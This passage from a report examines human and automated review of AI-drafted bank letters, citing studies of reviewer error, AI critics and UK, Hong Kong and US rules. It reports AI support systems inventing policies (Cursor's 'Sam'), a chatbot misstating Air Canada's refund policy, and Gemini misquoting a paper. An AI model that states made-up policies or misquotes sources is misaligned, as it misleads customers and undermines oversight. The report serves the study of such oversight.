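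All 14 came from noticing that identifying numbers did not match. When the mismatch was within one file, such as two different account numbers on one statement, reviewers reported it in 9 of 23 files. When they had to compare two files, they reported it in 5 of 78. They also complained about the look of some statements, but genuine statements looked the same.

Someone approving the letter to the retired saver would face the harder version of this task, because finding the letter's faults means checking it against the account's terms and the customer's file.

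The study is tiny, included no genuine files for comparison, and comes from a company that sells forgery detection. The pay was also low, at $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours. That works out to roughly one and a half to four minutes per file, which may be close to the time a busy approver has for each draft.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment at a German savings bank. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten personal loans as investments, first alone and then after seeing an AI model's rating of the default risk. Their judgements moved towards the model's, but their final recommendations still differed from the model's 30% of the time. Overriding the model brought no measurable gain, as the accuracy of the bankers' final advice was within about three percentage points of the model's, a gap that chance could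 explain.

One likely reason is that the bankers had the same seven facts about each loan as the model. A letter approver who sees only the draft and the passages the generator used is in a similar position.

Yang and colleagues then passed the advice to the bank's customers, who followed it more closely when they heard that a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. A follow-up experiment suggested that they did so out of emotional trust, not because they believed the advice was better. The extra trust left customers better off in this trial. By inference, it would leave them worse off if the letter were bad, because a customer may be more willing to move £40,000 into shares if a named adviser has signed the recommendation.

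### Doctors and drafted replies

Doctors who answer patients online do a task much closer to letter approval, in which they edit and send replies drafted by software. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 simulation in Boston in which six cancer specialists answered messages from invented patients, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. One or two doctors assessed each of the 100 drafts, giving 156 assessments. In 11 of these (7.1%) the doctor saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was. The share fund recommendation is a similar error, since it comes from misreading the customer's situation and not from a wrong fact.

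The drafts also changed what the doctors wrote. Replies they wrote unaided averaged 34 words, while the drafts averaged 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies covered much the same topics as the drafts. When writing unaided, doctors more often told the patient to come in or explained what they would do next. The drafts contained more general education and self-care advice.

Doctors also agreed with each other more when they started from a draft. Their average Cohen's kappa rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But two doctors who start from the same draft may also keep the same mistake, so a second approver who edits the same text is not an independent check.

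These findings don't show how often doctors fail to catch dangerous drafts. The 7.1% comes from assessments of the drafts before editing, and a longer reply that resembles the draft may be a better one.

In real clinics, staff reject most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use in other pilots, and nearly universal editing. This suggests that staff don't approve drafts blindly, but the drafts can add to their work. The New York software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to read. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors concluded that editing AI replies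 might take longer than writing new ones, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

Clinicians also seem to choose the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, Stanford, 2025) used a judge model to count errors in real drafts. The drafts clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded. However, some kinds of omission were more common in the drafts they used, as we would expect if people reject what looks wrong but don't notice what is missing.

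The judge's counts are rough. On 100 messages that a physician also reviewed, the better version of the judge found 59 of the 102 specific errors the physician had marked, and reported 75 that the physician had not. This version was given up to five past replies to similar messages, which raised its F1 from 26% to 50%. A bank could try giving its judge past letters that its compliance staff have approved.

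### Ship experts and their drafts

*Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* (Bach, Babic and colleagues, 2024) studied a help desk at DNV, a company that certifies ships. Its staff answer technical questions from shipping firms. When they click a button, GPT-3.5 drafts a reply based on the three most similar past cases.

Of 51 users who answered a survey, 43 agreed that the drafts were well written, but 44 disagreed that they were accurate. Thirty-six said they modified the drafts extensively. By their own account, these experts did not mistake fluent wording for accuracy. The drafts were wrong often enough to keep them suspicious, and most people trust a tool less after it has failed a few times. Approvers may well read a better generator's drafts less carefully because they see fewer errors, but this is an inference, since Bach and colleagues tested only one generator.

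They also compared 2,306 drafts with the replies that staff sent. The replies either stayed fairly close to the draft or had little in common with it. A bank that tracks these edits would learn which subjects its generator handles badly, but it could not tell whether an unchanged draft was good or the approver had barely read it.

### Why approvers miss errors

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point, would explain the edited replies in Boston. An approver who starts with a letter recommending a share fund is likely to ask whether the sentence about the fund is well worded, while someone who starts with the customer's question is more likely to ask whether the customer should hold shares at all.

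A "passed" label may add automation bias, which means relying on a system's verdict in place of one's own checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests a related effect, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer instead of a person. The model reviewed briefs written by another model and could look up lines in companies' accounts. Errors affected 30% of the drafts. When the prompt put the figure at 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft. A separate test shows why that matters:

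| Lookups allowed | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The result suggests that a bank with two judge models should not tell the second one that the first has passed the draft, though it is not direct evidence about people.

The best-documented problem is that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 *Nature* study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Later studies found the same effect among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

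How often people miss a target depends on how rare that kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. If 2% of a bank's drafts are bad, 1% of all drafts might give a wrong rate and 0.1% might leave out a withdrawal penalty. The approver could become good at noticing wrong rates but hardly ever notice a missing penalty.

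Attention seems to be part of the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's thoughts drifted during such searches, and put their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Habit can also matter. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who almost always answer "nothing there" may start to give that answer before they have finished looking. An approver who clicks "release" 300 times a day could do the same. A simple precaution would be to hold approved letters for a few minutes so that the approver can recall one.

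Applying these results to letters is an inference, since reading a paragraph differs from scanning a picture of a suitcase. Letters may be harder in one respect, because an approver has to open the customer's file to tell whether a recommendation is unsuitable, while a searcher can recognise a knife on sight.

### What triage does to a reviewer

Triage changes how often reviewers see an error. In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts, about 26% of flagged drafts are bad, compared with about 0.3% of those that passed. If people review letters the way they review images, they should be good at spotting errors in the flagged drafts and bad at spotting them in the drafts that passed.

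Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person working without a checker misses 30% of the 200 bad drafts, and that the same person misses only 10% of those in a flagged queue. The number of bad letters that reach customers then depends on how carefully anyone reads the drafts that passed:

| Arrangement | Bad letters sent if the checker catches 85% | Bad letters sent if it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
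| No checker, a person reads everything | 60 | 60 |
| Checker added, the person misses half of the bad drafts that passed | 32 | 52 |
| Checker added, nobody reads the drafts that passed | 47 | 92 |

The better checker helps the bank even if staff don't review any of the drafts it passes. But the bank would be worse off with the weaker checker than with none if the "passed" label led approvers to miss more than 60% of the bad drafts that carry it. The bank should therefore measure a checker's catch rate before letting staff review passed drafts less carefully.

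Full approval also requires people to read the 9,340 drafts that passed, which takes 467 hours at three minutes each. In the second row of the table, this reading catches 15 bad letters, or one for every 31 hours of work.

### People working with AI critics

A checker can also help the approver by pointing out possible faults instead of giving only a verdict. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The researchers paid programmers to plant subtle errors in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught far more of these errors than other programmers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

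Some programmers started from CriticGPT's critique and could keep, change or delete its comments. Their critiques were much more complete than those of people working alone. They were about as complete as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems and trivial complaints. The programmers often deleted comments but less often added any, so they mainly removed false alarms and seldom found what the critic had missed. If letter approvers behave the same way, a person placed after a critic will prevent needless rewriting of good drafts but catch few of the 30 bad drafts that the critic passed.

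The same project ran the critic on answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person who could read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques substantially lowered the ratings of 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference somewhat overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had flagged a problem.

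AI critics are much stronger now. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had current models and two commercial review tools check them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, counting an error as caught if any system reported it. Earlier experiments found that panels of judges gained little from extra members, but those panels decided by majority vote. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also have increased as systems were combined.

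All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting something from the paper. Clinicians at Stanford seem to have had trouble catching omissions too. If so, human reviewers and AI critics both tend to miss them, and a bank would do better to check messages against a list of required disclosures.

A critic's objection also needs checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, expert scientists who assessed AI-written reviews of papers recorded five cases of misquotation or invented quotations. In one, Gemini 3.0 misquoted a paper and then called the misquoted statement wrong. Code can find such errors by searching the source for the quoted words, and should do so before the approver sees the objection.

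### Remedies for weak review

The most obvious improvement is to show each claim next to its source, so that reviewers can compare them on one screen instead of across two documents. The loan reviewers reported mismatches in 39% of files that contained both numbers and 6% of those that did not. The two groups of files also differed in other ways, so the figures are only suggestive.

Showing people more information can also make them worse at finding some errors. FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an experiment in which consumers looked for errors in credit decisions made with AI. AFIA, an Australian finance industry body, says in its summary, *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, that simply listing the data the AI had used made wrong inputs harder to spot, though it helped people challenge faulty logic. A bank should therefore test its approval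 screen on staff before relying on it. Highlights also can't mark a missing sentence, and they may draw attention away from the gap.

A second remedy is to have approvers commit to a judgement before they see the checker's verdict. The savings bank experiment used this order, and also hid the model's recommendation so that bankers had to think about the risk rating. But every banker followed the same order, so the experiment can't show that the order helped. For letters, the approver could first answer one or two questions from the customer's file, such as when the customer needs the money. If the answer is "in two years", a letter recommending a share fund should look wrong. This takes time, so it suits advice better than routine replies.

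Planted errors have the strongest experimental support, though it comes from a simple task. Many countries require airport screening systems to project fake weapons into images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students looking for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, planting known targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68% to 76%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The gain seems to come from making targets feel more common.

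When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind. A bank that plants only wrong interest rates may train its staff to find only wrong interest rates. It also needs to plant letters with missing penalties, unsuitable recommendations and true but misleading boasts. To make errors seem common among the drafts that passed, the bank would need about 460 planted letters a month, which would raise the share of bad drafts there from 0.3% to 5% and add 23 hours of reading. The software must also make sure that no planted letter can reach a customer.

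Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only short bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers got feedback helped, but these also raised false alarms. In breast screening, planted cases did no better than having two people read each image, according to the subtitle of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Becker and colleagues point out that the evidence on second readers is also mixed.

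Planted errors measure how careful staff are, even if they do not make staff more careful. The bank needs to plant many for each person, because an approver who catches 8 out of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Random full reviews catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. A second person reads a sample of released letters alongside the terms and the customer's file, without seeing the verdict or the first approver's notes. This measures the whole system, but it is slow. If 15 bad letters remain among the roughly 9,300 that passed, a random sample of 500 will miss all of them nearly half the time, so the bank would need to pool several months of samples. It could also sample advice letters more heavily, because errors in them do more harm.

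Limiting how many drafts people approve makes sense if they read less when tired or hurried, but forcing people to slow down failed in the laboratory, which suggests that extra minutes alone may not help. Requiring specific comparisons is a better use of the time. The loan reviewers found every real sign of alteration by checking identifying numbers against each other, and the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught more as it looked up more lines. For the retired saver's letter, three comparisons would be enough: the rate against the account's terms, the fund against her deadline, and the letter against the list of required disclosures. A bank can also reduce the load, for example by not drafting replies to messages that need none.

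## Incidents, rulings and regulators' reviews

Banks rarely publish the messages they send that contain errors, so the two best-documented cases come from outside finance. In both, a customer asked an ordinary question and received a fluent but false answer. One case led to a tribunal ruling against Air Canada, and the other to a public apology from the company behind Cursor, a code editor.

### A refund that Air Canada did not offer

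In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page that set out this policy.

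In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers, because the chatbot was part of its website. It also found that the chatbot's link to another page of the site did not excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another.

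The ruling does not bind other courts, but a bank should not assume that a link to the terms makes up for a false sentence in a letter. A UK bank would also have to answer to the FCA.

A groundedness check would probably have caught this error if it had the bereavement policy as its source. It would have split the reply into claims and found that the policy confirms that reduced fares exist but contradicts the claim about applying after travel. If it had only a general page about refunds, it might have found a refund form and passed the reply.

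Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model. Moffatt's conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. If it used stored answers, staff only needed to check each answer against the policy once, and again whenever either changed, rather than check every message as it went out. A bank that uses approved wording needs to do the same, because an error in a template goes to everyone who asks the question.

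### A policy that Cursor did not have

In April 2025, Cursor began logging users out when they switched between computers. One user emailed the company's support address and received a reply signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. Sam was an AI system, and the company had no such policy. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the founders, apologised and said customers could use as many machines as they liked. The likely cause of the logouts was a recent change to how the software handled login sessions. The company also started labelling support emails written by AI.

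This error is harder to catch than Air Canada's because no document contradicted it, as companies seldom list the policies they don't have. A checker that holds a reply only when a source contradicts it would have passed this one. To catch the error, the checker needed the full subscription terms and an instruction to hold any claim about policy that they did not support. Without those terms, a judge model might well have rated the claim plausible, since many software companies do limit the number of devices.

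Even the right check would have stopped only the false reply. It would not have produced the true explanation, a technical fault, because that could not be found in the subscription terms. The safest action was to pass the message to a person, who could ask the engineers. A support worker approving the draft would also have had a good chance of catching the error, because staff usually know whether their company limits customers to one device. They would be less likely to catch a small mistake in a policy that does exist.

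| | Air Canada | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Customers can claim the fare after travelling | A subscription covers one device |
| Source text the checker needed | The bereavement policy | The full subscription terms |
| Correct label | Contradicted | Absent |
| Right action | Correct the answer | Hold it and ask a person |

### Warnings in finance

In finance, the public record for 2026 contains more warnings and guidance than rulings on particular messages. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* predicts action by the regulator, but "AI failings" could cover anything from a wrong letter to poor record-keeping.

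Incident reports may provide better information. *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (Mercer, 2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in October that major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses. If a bank's checker stopped 500 letters that all quoted an expired rate, that could reasonably count as a near miss. Such reports would help other banks more than complaint counts because they would describe errors that customers never saw, though they would still leave out errors that nobody noticed.

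### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA does not plan to write separate rules for AI. It applies its existing ones, mainly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of the business. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* confirms that both remain unchanged after the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026.

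Firms have found it hard to work out what these general duties mean for a language model. A parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA responded with *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from the FCA's supervision of firms, its discussions with industry and its own testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an account by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

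Mercer reports that the examples add no new requirements, and that they address testing results across customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruptions.

Testing a checker on different groups of customers matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 20 of the bank's 200 bad drafts a month are addressed to vulnerable customers, such as people who are recently bereaved or in debt. The checker could catch only 58% of those drafts and 88% of the rest, and its overall rate would still be 85%. About 8 of the 30 missed drafts would then go to vulnerable customers. A general sample would not reveal this, because 20 bad drafts a month are too few to measure a rate well. The bank would have to collect extra drafts written to vulnerable customers.

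WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the Consumer Duty itself. Where AI influences customer communications, the law firm advises companies to test the outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and to document the tests and any repairs. Suitability is the hardest of these for current checkers to assess, because most of them never see the customer's file.

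Mercer reports that firms remain responsible for AI services supplied by third parties, and Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) raises the same concern. A bank that rents both its generator and its checker therefore can't rely on the supplier's test results alone. Evidence that a newer version of a commercial checker can do worse than the one it replaces supports this conclusion.

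Human oversight is less settled. The Senior Managers Regime requires someone to answer for the system, but that person might only check monthly error rates and never read a draft. *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (Investment Week, 2026) argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone reads the FCA's examples as a reason to set different controls for different uses, with the most care where AI informs decisions that could cost customers a lot of money.

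### Agents that act as well as write

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. It includes technology companies even though, according to Mercer, the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit.

The FCA is also working on a framework with industry, other regulators and AI developers. Mercer lists four subjects for it: how an agent proves its identity, what authority a customer has delegated to it, who is accountable, and how it carries out transactions. A bank that checks only text would miss some transaction errors, and recovering a payment is harder than correcting a letter. For example, an agent could write "I have moved £4,000 to your savings account" after moving £40,000. The message might match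 the customer's request, so the checker would also need the transaction record to catch the error.

According to the law firm TLT, the Mills Review describes a scale of AI autonomy with five roles for people, ranging from operating AI as a tool to overseeing agents that do the work. Human approval of drafts falls between the two, because the model writes and recommends but a person decides. The FCA expects people to move towards the overseeing end by 2030. If they do, a rule requiring a person to approve each message would increasingly conflict with how firms organise the rest of their work.

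The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, wants clear expectations on records, escalation and disputes in cases with no human involved, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI*. One example is a customer's AI agent exchanging messages with a firm's chatbot. There may be nobody on either side who read the messages, so if the two systems interpret a withdrawal penalty differently, the log is the only evidence of what the customer was told.

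### AI Live Testing

Under AI Live Testing, firms try out AI systems in real markets with help from FCA staff and Advai, a London AI-testing company. According to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), the programme aims to help firms deploy AI with confidence and help the regulator understand the risks. The programme includes work on "output-driven validation", which means judging a system by what it produces. This suits language models, whose inner workings a bank usually can't inspect.

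An announcement by the FCA (2026) lists the participants:

| Group | Firms |
|---|---|
| First | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl |
| Second, testing since April 2026 | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |

Several of the projects involve messages to customers. According to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*, the uses explored include financial advice, debt resolution and complaints handling. The second group of projects includes insights into credit scores and "targeted support" for investments, in which a firm makes suggestions designed for a group of similar customers. A checker for targeted support would have to confirm both that the customer belongs to the group and that the suggestion is right for the group.

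Testing ends this month, and the FCA will publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The programme could produce figures that banks' own reports have lacked, such as how many bad drafts a checker missed in real use, but the FCA has not promised to publish them. The results will come from volunteer firms that the FCA selected and supported, so other firms will probably do somewhat worse.

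### Two experiments by the FCA

*Money Talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes the FCA's own tests of language models. It is research and does not set out what the regulator expects of firms.

In the first pilot, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained 241 financial and economic terms in simple language. Each model received three kinds of prompt: a bare request, one with more direction, and one with 20 worked examples. FCA staff marked the explanations from 1 to 5 on accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon and the quality of the example. Two people marked the output of each combination of model and prompt. Over 90% of the explanations scored 4 or 5.

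Software used a formula to score how hard the words and sentences in the same explanations were, and a second program scored how close each explanation was in meaning to a reference definition. GPT-4's explanations were much easier to read than the originals. But Ahmed and colleagues show in their annexes that all six combinations averaged between 0.64 and 0.67 on one measure of closeness in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

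The human and automated scores were only very weakly correlated. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that thorough testing needs both, because they measure different things. An expert can recognise a new explanation that improves on the reference, while the similarity program gives it a lower score because it differs. The formula is probably a better guide to readability than an expert, who no longer notices jargon.

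The correlation may be low partly because of the marks themselves. If nearly every explanation scores 4 or 5, there is little variation for any other measure to match. The automated methods were also simple and did not include a judge model, so the result is not evidence that a judge would disagree with experts as much. Ahmed and colleagues suggest testing a judge model next, but expect that it would need validation for this use and would be unlikely to replace all manual review.

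Many checkers would struggle to catch the reported errors. The prompt asked the models to write as if for an 8-year-old, and one model explained compound interest as money fruit that a person replants. Another explanation implied that the money on a debit card was magic. Both could give a reader a false idea without containing a wrong figure that code could find.

The second pilot tested whether correct information helps people choose. Participants picked a savings account in a simulated purchase. One group had a page of questions and answers, another had that page and a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. A language model wrote the chatbot's answers, but participants could only choose questions from a fixed list.

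People with only the chatbot were worse at choosing the right account than people in the other two groups. Most participants used the chatbot little, so they saw less information, but even those who used it a lot did worse. People in the groups with a chatbot were still more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future. A bank that asked its customers whether they liked the chatbot would have wrongly concluded that it helped them.

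A chatbot with fixed questions is much more limited than a current assistant, so the effect may be a different size with current assistants, but the method still applies. A checker examines one message at a time, so it can pass every message even when the customer ends up with the wrong account. To detect that, a bank has to test with customers and measure what they choose.

### Where the rules require a person

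Hong Kong has the most direct requirement. In November 2024 its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular on language models to the firms it licenses. The SFC classes investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses, and expects a person to check the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. It also expects firms to validate the model, keep monitoring it, and test whether small changes in a prompt change the answer. Firms can adopt lighter controls for less risky uses.

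If a firm covered by the circular wrote the sample letter to the retired saver, someone would have to review the recommendation of the Global Share Fund. A review limited to factual accuracy could pass the recommendation, because the fund exists and its risk warning is correct. The fault is that the fund is unsuitable for the saver, which the firm's separate suitability duty covers, so the reviewer should check the customer's file as well as the fund's documents.

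In the US, FINRA generally requires a supervisor to approve text in advance only if it goes to more than 25 retail investors. Text that goes to 25 or fewer counts as correspondence, and FINRA's Rule 3110 on supervision lets a firm decide, based on risk, how much of it to review and when. The firm must record who reviewed a message and what they did about it, and merely opening the message does not count as a review.

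It is less clear which rule applies if a chatbot gives 26 customers the same answer in a month. Under FINRA's guidance, the category of a chatbot's messages depends on their nature and how many people receive them, so a firm should track repeated answers.

FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm that uses a model to review correspondence needs policies on the model's reliability and accuracy. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA also suggests logging prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people regularly review outputs for errors and bias. It warns about agents that act without human approval, but neither document requires a person to approve each chat reply.

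The FCA lets firms choose how to check messages but holds them responsible for the result in every case. No general FCA rule requires a person to read each message, and automated investment services already operate in the UK without an adviser reviewing each recommendation.

| Regulator | Who must review before release | What the firm decides |
|---|---|---|
| SFC, high-risk uses | A person, for each output that gives a client advice, recommendations or research | How the reviewer works |
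| FINRA, text for more than 25 retail investors | A qualified supervisor, once for each text, with some exceptions | How to check later uses |
| FINRA, correspondence | Nobody in general | How much to review, and when, according to risk |
| FCA | Nobody in general | The whole method, provided that the firm meets its duties |

### For and against mandatory approval

Supporters of mandatory approval can point out that people notice things the bank never told its software to look for. If a customer mentions in passing that her husband has died, a model might answer only her question about the interest rate. Linklaters, a law firm, warns that automation can remove the nuance of human support, which is a particular risk for vulnerable customers. The ombudsman also worries that rigid systems overlook complex or unusual kinds of vulnerability.

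A simple rule is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check the records to see whether a named person released a letter. Establishing whether a bank's checker is good enough takes much more work, and the bank itself may not know. But the records show only that someone pressed the button, and the evidence on approvers suggests that they miss many errors, especially rare ones and omissions. A mandatory rule could therefore provide someone to blame without improving many letters.

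The delays caused by approval are easier to estimate. At three minutes a draft, a chat with eight replies would take 24 minutes longer, even if an approver were always available. A customer who writes on a Friday evening might have to wait until Monday. That is tolerable for someone choosing a pension, but someone who has just noticed a fraudulent payment could lose a lot of money.

If staff find half of the bad drafts missed by the checker that catches 85% of them, they stop one for every 31 hours of reading, which costs about £930 at an assumed £30 an hour. That is worth paying to stop a bad recommendation to put £40,000 into shares, since a 10% fall would cost the customer £4,000, but it is far too much for a message about opening hours. If the checker catches only 60% of bad drafts, 80 get through, and each one staff stop costs about £350.

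Banks would pass some of these costs on to customers, or stop offering help to those with little money. Freshfields (2026) reports the Mills Review's finding that consumers most want AI's help with complex, high-stakes matters such as debt, pensions and investments. Wrong answers also do the most harm in these matters, so a rule that covers only high-risk messages would delay the help people want most.

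Customers who can't get a quick answer from their bank may ask a general chatbot instead. In an FCA survey of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, about 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, Mercer reports. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew they would have no formal route to redress after advice from a general-purpose tool. A bank, by contrast, is accountable for its replies, even imperfect ones. Whether mandatory approval protects customers therefore depends partly on what they do while they wait, which neither survey measured.

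PwC proposes a middle course in which the software passes a customer to a person when it detects low confidence, emotional stress or signs of vulnerability. This would keep most chats fast but miss some of the cases that matter. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as Cursor's support system apparently did, and many people do not mention that they are in difficulty. The retired saver's message gives no sign of stress, so only a trigger based on the subject would send her letter to a person.
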